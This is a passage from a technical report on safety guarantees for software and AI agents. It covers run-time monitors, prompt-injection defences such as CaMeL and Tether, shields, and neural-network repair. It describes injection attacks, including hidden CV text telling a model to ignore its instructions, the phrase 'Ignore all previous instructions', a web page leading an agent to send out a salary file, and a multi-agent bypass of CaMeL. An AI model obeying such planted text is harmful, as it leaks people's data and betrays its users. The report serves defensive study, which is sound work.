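Yang and colleagues argue that safe deployment depends on how often catastrophic events might occur, not on whether they can. Much of engineering works on this basis. Aviation regulators, for instance, require catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. Even a proof about software holds only if the hardware works, and hardware has a failure rate. Insisting on worst-case guarantees can also make a system worse. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, records the concern that overestimating the worst case could make systems so cautious that they are less safe. A car that brakes for every shadow that might be a pedestrian may well cause more collisions than it prevents.

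The comparison with aviation is flawed, however, because copies of a language model don't fail independently. By the rule of three, showing through testing that a complete system fails no more than once per billion hours would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If two independent units each fail once in 1,000 flights, both fail on the same flight only once in a million flights. This works for parts that wear out at random, but copies of a program share their errors, as the copies in Ariane 5's main and backup units did. Copies of a language model also share their weaknesses, so a prompt that breaks one will probably break the others, possibly in millions of conversations at once.

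According to the workshop report, probabilistic guarantees can also miss rare events, are fragile when the inputs change, and are hard to combine with the guarantees of the traditional software around the model. Worst-case guarantees are stronger, according to the report, but they are hard to obtain for large systems and also require assumptions about the environment.

A statistical standard therefore seems right for a component whose errors people can correct and whose inputs nobody chooses maliciously, such as a network that sorts holiday photographs. It is much less convincing for an agent that reads emails from strangers and has permission to delete a company's database, because one failure may be too many and the strangers decide what the agent reads. No one can guarantee that the model will never write the command to delete the database, since every text has a positive probability.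 But the command takes effect only if an ordinary program executes it, and a developer can prove that this program always rejects it.

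## Stopping violations while the system runs

A program that rejects every command to delete a database, whatever led the model to write it, applies an old technique. Java, Python, Go and Rust treat array indices the same way. Before each access, the program tests the index, roughly like this:

```c
if (x < 0 || x >= 5)
  abort();      /* stop the program */
a[x] = 0;
```

With this bounds check, the write stays inside the array in every run. The program reaches the last line only if the test has just found x between 0 and 4, so the guarantee holds however the program got x, even if an attacker chose it or a neural network produced it.

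A bounds check adds a comparison to every array access, which is why C leaves it out. Compilers for safer languages reduce this overhead by removing checks where they can prove that the index is always in range. A failed check also stops the program. For a web server, a crash is usually better than a memory error that lets an attacker run code. But on Ariane 5, the inertial reference unit shut down when it detected an overflow, and the rocket was lost as a result.

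### What a monitor can enforce

A bounds check is a small run-time monitor, a component that checks a system's steps and stops the system before it takes a forbidden one. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) covers monitors that check each step before the system takes it, then either allow it or end the run. Firewalls, operating-system kernels and the hardware that keeps one program out of another's memory all work this way. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce safety properties and no others.

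The proof rests on what a monitor can't know:

- It sees only the current run, so its verdict can't depend on what happens in other runs. This excludes non-interference, because only a comparison of two runs shows a leak.
- It can't see the future. If the steps so far are unacceptable, it must stop the run now, even if a later step would have put things right, because the run might end before that step. So once the beginning of a run is unacceptable, every continuation must be unacceptable too.
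- It must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, or it never rejects it at all.

If a run σ breaks the rule, the two previous points imply that the monitor rejects it after some step i and that every continuation of those first i steps also breaks the rule. The rule therefore meets the 1985 definition of a safety property.

In one of Schneider's examples, a seller takes payment. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything after the payment except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting. Eventual delivery is a liveness property.

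The converse of the theorem is false, because monitors can't enforce every safety property. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property because it has a deadline. A monitor could halt the whole system after 9.9 seconds, but the clock would keep running and the wait would still exceed ten seconds. Halting would work if the limit were a number of program steps, because a halted program takes no more steps. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's account by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

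Monitors with more powers can enforce more properties. For example, a monitor that can hold back a customer's payment until the goods arrive can ensure that no payment completes without a delivery.

### Instructions and data in one channel

A bounds check tests a number. The equivalent check for a language model would test the input text and block anything dangerous, which prompt injection makes very hard. In a prompt injection attack, the model treats text as an instruction when the developer meant it to be data. Suppose a recruiter's system prompts a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, then appends each CV. A candidate can add hidden text with an instruction to ignore the earlier instructions and approve the CV, and the model may follow it.

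Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, argue that this resembles memory corruption. A buffer overflow can let an attacker run their own code because a computer keeps a program's data and instructions in the same memory. For instance, the address at which the program will continue when the current function ends may be stored near an array. An attacker who can write past the end of the array can replace that address with the location of bytes they supplied, and the processor may then execute those bytes as instructions. Similarly, a prompt combines the developer's instructions and the stranger's text in a single sequence of tokens, any part of which can act as a command.

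Decades of patching have not eliminated memory corruption in C and C++. Williams-King and colleagues describe how each new defence met a new attack, and they put memory errors at about 70% of reported vulnerabilities. Programmers prevented these errors by either proving their code correct or moving to a memory-safe language, where they can't occur. Defences for language models are still at the patching stage. According to Williams-King and colleagues, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" overrode developers' instructions to OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024. Developers usually have to train a model further to defend against a new attack, which may be only one sentence long. Williams-King and colleagues conclude that developers should separate commands from data by design.

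The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a more pessimistic view in December 2025. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares the attack with one on databases. A website might look up a customer's orders by pasting a name into a command:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = '...'
```

If someone enters `x' OR 'a'='a` as their name, the first quotation mark ends the name early and the rest becomes part of the command. The condition is then true for every row, so the website returns everybody's orders. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a placeholder for the name and sending the name separately. The database parses the command before it reads the name, so it treats a quotation mark in the name as an ordinary character.

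David C argues that this cure has no counterpart in a language model. The model predicts the next token in a sequence and has no separate category for instructions. Developers can mark which text is data, or train the model to give priority to their instructions. Both make attacks harder, but neither creates a boundary between instructions and data. Filters that look for known phrases fail because an attacker can reword the attack in endless ways. A confused deputy is a privileged program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges for the attacker. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks nobody may ever fully fix prompt injection.

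Both sides trace the problem to the same shared channel, expect attackers to keep getting past models trained to resist them, and want protection that comes from the design of the system. They differ on whether the fix for memory corruption would also work for language models, and David C seems to be right that it wouldn't work inside today's models. A processor can't tell instructions from data by their content either, since both are bytes. But executing an instruction is a distinct event at a known address, so the hardware can refuse to execute anything at an address reserved for data. In a language model, there is no such event when a sentence in an email starts to act as an instruction. Every token affects the prediction through the same weights, and the email's tokens have to affect it, because a summary that didn't depend on the email would be useless.

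### A two-state monitor for tool calls

A monitor can check an agent's tool calls. A language model can only produce text, so to send an email, it writes a tool call, which names a tool and its arguments in a fixed format. An ordinary program then reads the call and sends the email. A developer can add a check to that program just before the action, as a bounds check is placed just before an array access.

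David C recommends such safeguards over attempts to keep malicious text away from the model, and passes on the rule of thumb that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue more strictly that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The simplest of their six designs lets a model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. A customer service agent of this kind might fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. Text in the results can't hijack the agent, but the design greatly limits what the agent can do.

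A monitor can leave the agent more freedom. Suppose the rule is that an agent must never send anything outside the company after reading a private file. Schneider used almost the same rule as an example in 2000, long before anyone had such agents. The monitor needs two states, "clean" and "exposed", and starts in "clean":

| State | Tool call | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Read a private file | Allows it and switches to "exposed" |
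| Clean | Anything else | Allows it |
| Exposed | Send something outside | Stops the agent |
| Exposed | Anything else | Allows it |

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to a customer. The page contains hidden text instructing the agent to open `salaries.xlsx` and send it to a stranger, and the model follows the instruction. The monitor allows the agent to read the page and open the salary file, but switches to "exposed" when the file is opened. When the agent then tries to send the email, the monitor stops it. The monitor never reads the text of the page, so rewording the injection wouldn't have got the email through.

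The proof uses an invariant, as for any safety property. Once the system reads a private file, the monitor stays in the "exposed" state, where it blocks all outside messages.

The rule also prevents leaks, even though defining a leak requires comparing two runs. If two runs differ only in what the private file contains, and the model makes the same random choices in both, the runs are identical until the agent opens the file. After that, the agent sends nothing outside in either run. An outsider therefore receives the same messages in both, which is non-interference. The monitor enforces a stricter rule than non-interference requires, and Schneider notes that monitors against leaks always do. As a result, an agent that has looked at its user's private calendar can no longer email the dentist to book an appointment, even if the email would reveal nothing.

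The guarantee also depends on "read" and "send" covering every way of reading and sending. Schneider warns that some ways of sending a message may lie deep inside a system. An agent that can run programs might send data from inside a Python script. It might also show the user an image whose web address contains the secret, which the user's browser sends when it loads the image. And if the agent copies the salary file into a public folder, a new session starts in "clean" and stays there even after reading the copy.

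### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, tracks individual pieces of data instead of putting the whole agent into one state. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. Suppose the user writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting." CaMeL turns the request into a short program, something like this:

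```python
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
address = quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
title = quarantined("the document Bob wants", notes)
send_email(to=address, attach=fetch(title))
```

1. A privileged language model writes the program. It sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the notes, so nothing in the notes can add a line to the program.
2. An interpreter runs the program. Where a step requires understanding text, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. An injection in the notes can mislead this model, but the model can only return an answer.
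3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Here it records that `address` came from the notes.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a rule about these records. For example, the rule might allow emails to known contacts and require the user's approval for any other address.

The last two steps fix a weakness in an earlier design by Willison, which had the two models but no such records. In that design, an attacker who could edit the notes could replace Bob's address with their own. The quarantined model would return the false address, and the system would send the document there while running only the planned steps.

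Like a parameterised query, CaMeL's first step fixes the command before the data arrives. This is the separation that Williams-King and colleagues called for, but between programs rather than inside a model. The quarantined model is as confusable as David C says, but it has no privileges to misuse.

The data can still determine which branch runs if the program contains an "if" statement. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that when an agent emails today's schedule to the user's boss, an injection in the calendar can change what the email says.

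AgentDojo, the usual benchmark, has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated offices, banks and travel agencies. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a survey, reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks "while maintaining comparable task performance". In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a larger reduction in task performance in systems where one agent delegates work to others and each runs CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. This is partly because the privileged model has to write the program before any tool has run, so it needs the format of each tool's output in advance, whereas an ordinary agent can read the output and adapt.

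CaMeL is also slower. *ToolFence* (2026), which tested it as a rival method, attributes this to CaMeL's long programs, retries when a program fails, and extra calls to the quarantined model.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it, but results varied widely between models. For GPT-4.1 the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, might still work.

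The few attacks that got through CaMeL all exploited the same gap, which also appears in a demonstration with three agents. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker had put an instruction into the database. The coordinator's own program was safe, but it pasted the summary into its message to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the coordinator as its user and trusted the whole message, so it wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

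Schneider's monitors don't have this problem, because a run watched by two of them obeys both rules. CaMeL's guarantee depends on what an agent treats as trusted, and here one agent's data became another's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, as in a parameterised query. After this change, no attack in the benchmark succeeded, but the share of tasks completed on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 percentage points.

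### Shields for systems that can't simply stop

Ending the run always prevents a bad array access, but a car at full speed can't avoid a collision by switching off its computer. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error from rewards, use a kind of monitor called a shield. It checks each action the controller chooses and replaces a dangerous one with a safe one, so it has to intervene while a safe action still exists.

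For example, a controller might fill a 100-litre tank through a valve that lets in up to 2 litres per second and takes 3 seconds to close. Up to 6 litres can enter while the valve closes, so a monitor that waited until the tank was full would act too late. The valve must start closing by 94 litres to guarantee that the tank won't overflow. Leaving it open for another second could add 2 litres, so that is safe only at 92 litres or below. Above 92 litres, the shield closes the valve regardless of the controller's command.

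The general method starts with all the states in which nothing bad has happened. It removes every state where no action is guaranteed to keep the system in the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The shield then allows only actions guaranteed to keep the system in the remaining set. The controller can be a neural network of any size, because the calculation doesn't involve it. Since the shield also works during training, the controller can learn by trial and error without overflowing the tank.

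The calculation requires a model of the surroundings. If 3 litres can flow in per second and the model allows for less, the tank may overflow despite the shield. The shield also needs the current state as input. A sensor can measure a water level, but detecting a pedestrian ahead again requires a perception network.

Agents have a milder version of the same problem. When a monitor blocks a tool call, the agent may be left halfway through a task with no way to continue. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan and verifies it against the rules before calling any tool. If the monitor later blocks an action, the agent uses the plan to return to a permitted one. On several benchmarks, this method had 1.7 times the average success rate of the best earlier methods, with no rule violations.

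### Constrained decoding

A developer can also intervene earlier, when the model chooses its next token. In constrained decoding, a program tracks which tokens the rules allow next and sets the probability of all others to zero before sampling. The model then can't write a forbidden tool call.

Suppose a banking agent may pay only two people, Alice and Alan. Once the model has written `pay(to="Al`, the program allows only tokens that continue with "ice" or "an". Like a shield, the program has to look ahead. If it rejected only complete forbidden names, the model could write `pay(to="Alb` and get stuck, since no permitted name begins that way.

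*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies the idea to sequences of tool calls. Its system, Agent-C, checks calls or parts of calls as the model writes them. In one example, a rule requires the agent to call an authentication tool before another tool. If the model tries to skip authentication, Agent-C detects the violation and constrains the model to a compliant answer.

This works well for tool calls because they have a fixed format. It gives little protection in ordinary prose, where the model can express the same thing without using a banned word. It also doesn't ensure that the model makes a good choice. An agent prevented from paying a stranger may pay Alan instead, which the rules permit but the user never requested.

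### Rule languages for agents

A company may need dozens of rules for its agents, and it's easy to make mistakes when coding each one by hand, so several groups have designed languages for writing such rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, uses one called Cedar for its agent platform. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Cedar evaluates each request on its own, so the same request always gets the same answer. It can block an agent from sending email, but it can't express the two-state rule above, where the answer depends on what the agent did earlier.

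AWS released Dogwood in August 2026 to add that history. Its rules can depend on whether something has happened, how often, and the total of the amounts involved. In one example from the AWS documentation, an agent may act on something only if an earlier action in the session approved it.

Such rules are easy to get slightly wrong. Suppose an agent may transfer at most $5,000 in total and requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so all three go through. If it adds up requested transfers, the totals are $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, and the engine denies the last one. InfoQ notes that the two rules differ by one word. The first rule fails because the steps of the three transfers interleave, which is the same problem Lamport described.

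Automated reasoning tools can analyse a set of Cedar rules and prove things about it, but they can't analyse Dogwood's more powerful rules about history. The engine also needs a complete and trustworthy record of events. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which tested formal monitors on recorded attacks, likewise treats reliable records of where data came from as a precondition for any rule that depends on history. *ActGov* (2026) shows that the same argument to a tool may be harmless if the user typed it and malicious if it came from an untrusted email. But ActGov uses a language model to classify where arguments came from, so its rules are only as reliable as that classification.

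AWS also plans to add liveness properties to Dogwood. By Schneider's theorem, an engine that only allows or denies requests can't enforce liveness properties. The engine could report that an agent hasn't yet done something it should do, or remind the agent to do it.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of the two-state monitor, which can miss actions hidden inside scripts and secrets that move between files. The system runs each of an agent's commands in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds back its network traffic. From this record it infers actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the rules permit all of them, Tether applies the changes and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

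Every file has a label, such as "public" or "sensitive", and copying data also copies its label. In the running example, an agent uploads a harmless report to a website, which Tether allows. The agent then copies a sensitive inventory over the report, so the report becomes sensitive. When the agent runs the same upload command again, Tether blocks it. Tether still blocks the upload if the agent first copies the inventory through several temporary files.

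Tether can't track how data moves inside a running program, so if a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. A search through the whole disk therefore counts as reading every secret on it, and Tether may then block harmless actions.

The rules are written in Lean, a proof assistant like Rocq. Sistla and colleagues proved seven guarantees for a set of 24 rules, including that secret data never leaves the local network, and these hold for runs of any length. The proofs cover the actions that Tether infers, but the researchers could only test whether it infers the right ones. An attacking agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version, partly because Tether overlooked hard links, which give one file a second name. After several rounds of fixes, the rate was 0%.

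Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, on recorded runs of coding agents:

| Monitor | Attacks caught (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's rules as text | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The comparison is somewhat biased toward Tether because it includes only runs whose actions Tether can model, and because the researchers had refined the rules on runs from the benchmarks. Still, Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts, and it sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run.

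### Events that no monitor can recognise

This approach fails when judging an agent's actions requires understanding the content it works with. Sistla and colleagues left out such runs, which made up 28.2% of one benchmark and 22.1% of the other. For instance, an agent with permission to edit a program can add a malicious line to it. Rules about files and network addresses can't distinguish this from a legitimate edit, because the agent changes the right file and sends nothing off the machine.

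A monitor can enforce a rule only if it can recognise the forbidden event from the information it receives. It can recognise an attempt to open a file, because the operating system has to carry out the request, which specifies the file. Recognising misleading medical advice in a string of text would require a definition of harmful advice, which nobody has managed to write. Another language model can judge the text instead and may catch most of the bad cases, but this provides an error rate rather than a guarantee. Willison considers a 99% detection rate a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

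Asking the user to approve doubtful actions has a similar weakness. Willison worries that people who see too many such requests start to approve all of them. If they do, the check still runs before every action but no longer stops any.

An agent that does nothing passes every check described here. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule than the intended one also enforces the intended one, and that the strictest rule permits no runs. A proof that a monitor never lets a secret out therefore needs to be accompanied by a measure of how much the monitor interferes with legitimate work, such as the 4.7% of harmless runs that Tether blocked or the 21.6-point drop with CaMeL on AssetOpsBench. Unlike the proof, those figures come from particular benchmarks and may be quite different for another user's work.

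## Finding the cause of a violation and fixing it

After a verifier finds a counterexample or a monitor stops a run, developers still have to fix the underlying fault. A program's fault is usually in a specific part of the code, and correcting it there fixes it for every input that reaches that code. Fixing a trained network is harder because the weights that produced the wrong answer also produce many of the right ones, so changing them can cause new errors.

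### From a crash to a corrected line

Take the llama.cpp bug described earlier, where a test shrank a token's length to 32 bits before comparing it with the room in a buffer. Suppose a fuzzer generates a model file with a two-gigabyte token. A sanitizer, a set of checks that a compiler can add to a program for testing, stops the run at the first write outside the buffer and reports the line, which is the `memcpy`. The damage happens there, but the mistake is earlier. The `memcpy` copies `size` bytes, so the programmer looks for the test that should have rejected such a large `size` and finds the conversion. One possible repair makes the comparison in the wider type:

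```c
if (length < 0 || (size_t) length < size)
  return -1;                /* the token does not fit */
```

Any token that passes this test, including one nobody has tried, has a `size` of at most `length`, so the copy stays inside the buffer. A reviewer can check this argument in a minute. The program handles ordinary tokens as it did before.

### PHP's emergency fixes

Some violations have causes much larger than a single line of code. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a language that runs a large share of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes both as errors in how PHP's own code handled memory. One left half-initialised data behind and later treated it as valid. The other was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has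 already given back. Both could let an attacker run code on the server.

The half-initialised data came from the way PHP enforced its memory limit. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, explains that when a web request went over the limit, the memory allocator jumped out of whichever C function had called it. That function might already have stored a pointer to a structure it had not finished filling in. The code that cleaned up after the request then followed the pointer into the unfinished structure.

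The jump is one line of code, but removing it changed the guarantees for every function that allocates memory, and the fix required changes to 390 files. The memory limit is now soft. When a request exceeds it, the allocator records this, the function finishes its work, and PHP stops the request at the next safe point. Exceeding a second, higher limit ends the whole process immediately.

Knowing the cause was not enough to get it fixed. According to the PHP Foundation, a developer saw the first signs in 2024 while repairing something else, but nobody knew how to exploit them at the time. The security team couldn't agree on a fix, because each one it drafted broke compatibility, created a new way to overload servers, or required changes to many outside extensions. In August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif demonstrated an attack, and OpenAI reported the same root cause on the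 same day. PHP released a repair in October, but Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that the seven critical flaws patched by 19 November included an incomplete fix for the October ones.

### Removing the whole class

A memory-safe language prevents memory-safety errors, so developers don't have to fix them one by one. Google has written much of Android's new low-level code in Rust since about 2021. Memory-safety errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *The number of Android memory safety vulnerabilities has tumbled, and here's why*. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts the 2025 share below 20%.

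Vander Stoep also reports that Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million. A rate based on a single bug is very uncertain, but ten more bugs would raise the Rust rate only to 2.2 per million.

That one bug was a buffer overflow in a library that reads images. Rust lets programmers mark blocks of code as `unsafe` when they need operations that the compiler can't check, and about 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. Google caught the overflow before release, with help from a memory allocator that puts inaccessible pages around large allocations, so that running past the end of one crashes the program instead of silently corrupting memory.

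C code also improves with age, as long as nobody changes it much. Google (2024) calculated that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, because people gradually find and fix them. This is an average, and individual cases can differ greatly from it. Daubois found the same dangerous jump in the allocator of PHP 5.3, which dates from 2009.

For networks, the nearest counterpart to a memory-safe language is an architecture that can't violate a particular safety property, such as an 8-bit network whose weights are too small to overflow the accumulator. Nobody has an architecture that always classifies pedestrians correctly, so developers have to repair networks after training.

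### A wrong output with no faulty line

Bollig's second network, from the beginning of this report, is small enough to repair by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂), h₃ = ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)

y = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07

For inputs between 0 and 100, the output should be within 1 of the larger input, but the inputs 100 and 0 give 107.9. Ten numbers define the network. Changing any one of 0.33, the first 1.03, 0.24, 0.97 and 0.07 can bring this output into range, and nothing in the network identifies one of these five as the mistake.

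Suppose a developer lowers 0.97 to 0.9. The output for 100 and 0 is now 100.7, which is acceptable. But the output for 100 and 50 falls from 99.4 to 95.8, which is a new violation. Changing any one of the other four numbers enough to correct the output for 100 and 0 also makes the output for 100 and 50 too low.

A repair that works changes two numbers, setting both 0.33 and −0.1 to zero. The network then computes

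y = 0.9972x₂ + 0.9991 × ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.07,

which stays within 0.21 of the larger input over the whole range. The −0.1 was not among the five suspects, because setting it to zero has no effect on the output for 100 and 0. It matters because it offsets the 0.33 over most of the range, but the ReLU in h₂ cuts the offset off when x₂ is small. The counterexample alone gives no hint of this.

### Retraining on counterexamples

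The usual repair is to add the counterexample, with its correct answer, to the training examples and train further. In Bollig's network, a training step on the inputs 100 and 0 would lower exactly the five suspect weights and leave the weight of −0.1 unchanged, since training adjusts only the weights that affect the error. Training would also need other examples to find the better repair.

Retraining alone does not guarantee the right answer, even on the added example, though developers can check that example by running the network once. They also hope that the answers to similar inputs will improve, and these often do, as with the simulated spacecraft controllers described earlier. But retraining changes weights that also determine the answers to every other input, and any of those answers may get worse.

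A verifier can make the result more reliable. It looks for a counterexample, and training then continues with that example included. These two steps alternate until the verifier finds no more counterexamples and proves the property. The proof applies to the final network regardless of how it was trained. However, the procedure may never finish, and the network can stop satisfying other properties during the additional training.

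### Editing weights under constraints

Provable repair calculates the new weights instead of training them. If only the output layer may change, the values of h₁, h₂ and h₃ for any given input stay fixed. For the inputs 100 and 0 they are 33, 0 and 103. Call the four numbers of the output layer a, b, c and d. The requirement for this input is then

99 ≤ 33a + 103c + d ≤ 101,

which is linear in the unknowns. A developer can write one such condition for each input on a list, including inputs whose answers are already right and should remain so, and a standard solver finds the smallest change that satisfies them all or proves that there is none.

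The guarantee covers only the inputs on the list. If the list contains the input pairs (100, 0) and (100, 50), one solution lowers 0.97 to 0.9 and raises 0.84 to 0.92. But for the unlisted pair (4, 93), the output then rises from 92.8 to 101.2. No choice of the four numbers works for the full range of inputs, because the problem comes from the point where h₂ switches off, and changing the output layer can't move that point.

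Changing a hidden layer is harder, since a new weight can switch ReLUs on or off, which makes the conditions nonlinear. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur avoid this problem by using the old weights to decide which ReLUs are on and the new ones to calculate the values. The method can guarantee the right answer on a list of inputs, or on every point of a line or a flat region in the input space. Elsewhere the answers may change, and Sotoudeh and Thakur measure the resulting loss of accuracy.

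### Locating suspicious neurons

A tool that repairs a large network also needs a way to choose which weights to change. One way is to use the patterns found by Prophecy, a tool that looks for neuron values that accompany a particular answer. Gopinath and colleagues describe another tool, NNrepair, which uses these patterns in place of the missing specification for an inner layer. NNrepair selects suspicious neurons and the connections leading into them, and adds an unknown correction to each. It then runs the network on examples with right and wrong answers, collects conditions on the corrections, and passes them to a solver.

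A repair of this kind is reliable only if the patterns are correct, and Prophecy has proved few of them. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, a verifier took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5, within the range of values seen in training. For a rule about the digit 2, the verifier ruled out confusion with six of the nine other digits and ran out of time on the other three.

The patterns were weak on a much larger model. Gopinath and colleagues applied Prophecy to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using 400 photographs of cars and trucks that CLIP had classified correctly and 97 that it had not. A rule for predicting correct answers made no mistakes on the training images and was right for 67% of the test images it covered. Their figures imply that CLIP classified about 100 of the 149 test images correctly, so choosing images at random would have done just as well,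 although they regard the result as showing potential. With 263,168 neuron values per image and a few hundred images, some pattern will fit the training set by luck.

### The repair problem

Wurm gives repair a precise form. A network has original parameters θ⁰, a set W lists the permitted parameters, and k is a budget. The question is whether

there is a θ in W that differs from θ⁰ in at most k places, such that f_θ(x) ∈ B for every x ∈ A,

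where A is a set of inputs, B the set of acceptable outputs, and f_θ the network with parameters θ. For Bollig's network and its property, the answer is no for k = 1 and yes for k = 2.

The budget exists because a network that fails certification is usually already part of a larger safety argument, and a small patch should leave the rest of that argument valid. But the budget k limits only how many weights change, and changing a single weight moved the output for 100 and 50 by 3.6. To protect other behaviour, the developer has to include that behaviour in A and B.

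The problem has the same "there is … for every" form as the search for a backdoor trigger, so it is probably harder than verification. Wurm also warns about rounding. Repair tools typically search among all real numbers and then round the result to a format the hardware can store, which is a different problem from searching among the storable numbers. If a chip stored weights in steps of 0.125, the 0.9 from the first attempted repair would become 0.875. The output for 100 and 0 would then be 98.1, which is wrong again, this time because it is too low.

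### What happens to earlier proofs

Before any repair, a verifier could have proved that Bollig's network meets its specification whenever x₂ is at least a tenth of x₁. Lowering the weight 0.97 to 0.9 makes this claim false, because the network then violates the specification on the inputs 100 and 50. Setting the weights 0.33 and −0.1 to zero leaves the claim true, but the old proof no longer applies because it used bounds computed from the old weights. After any change to the weights, a developer who wants the same guarantees has to run the verifier again for every property.

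Programs avoid much of this repetition by being modular:

```c
/* returns a number from 0 to 15 */
int position(int i, int k);

buf[position(i, k)] = 0;
```

If `buf` has room for 16 integers, the proof that the write stays in bounds uses only the comment, which is the contract of `position`. A programmer can rewrite `position` completely, and the proof about the write remains valid as long as somebody proves that the new version still returns a number from 0 to 15. Most repairs in a program of a million lines therefore need only local re-checking, except when a repair changes a contract that many functions rely on, as PHP's did.

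Networks can have something like a contract. Gopinath and colleagues suggest splitting the proof of a property at a middle layer, using one of Prophecy's patterns σ. One half shows that every allowed input produces σ at that layer, and the other shows that σ always leads to an acceptable output. If a repair changes only the layers after the split, the first half remains valid. A programmer chooses a contract and writes the function to meet it, but σ has to be found in a network that nobody designed around it, and there may be no pattern for which both halves are true.

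Guarantees that don't depend on a model's weights still hold after any retraining. A monitor that blocks an agent from sending private files works the same way for a retrained model. The proof for SMiLE, the design that clips a network's internal values, also still holds as long as the limits and the final layer stay the same. This is a strong reason to put the guarantee outside the trained part of a system that developers expect to retrain often.

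### Whether a fix reaches similar cases

A programmer could make a failing test pass by adding `if (x1 == 100 && x2 == 0) return 100;`. This corrects the output for one input but leaves the bug, and a reviewer would notice the line and reject it. Retraining a model can also correct only the failing case, but the change is spread over millions of weights, where no reviewer can see it. The only way to find out whether retraining fixed the underlying problem is to test other cases.

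*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's use of training to fix misbehaviour in older versions of its model Claude. Training on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved Claude's score on that test but not its results on separate audits. Training it on a rather different task, advising people on ethical dilemmas, generalised better and cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

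These results suggest that the content of the training matters more than how closely it resembles the failure. The obvious repair is to train the model on cases like those in the test, but a good score on that test is then poor evidence of how the model behaves in other cases. Developers therefore need a second set of cases that they never use for training.

More broadly, though, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works at Anthropic too, so this is a developer's judgement of its own methods. Both accounts can be true, since a method can carry over unusually well in one study even if most attempts don't.

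Software fixes can also fail to generalise, as PHP's incomplete fix did. But fixes that work accumulate, which is why old code has fewer vulnerabilities. Further training can unintentionally undo an earlier fix to a model, and a model trained from scratch keeps none of the old weights. Developers can reuse the training examples and tests, but they have to check each time whether the resulting model has the fix.

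### Identifiers, owners and "fixed"

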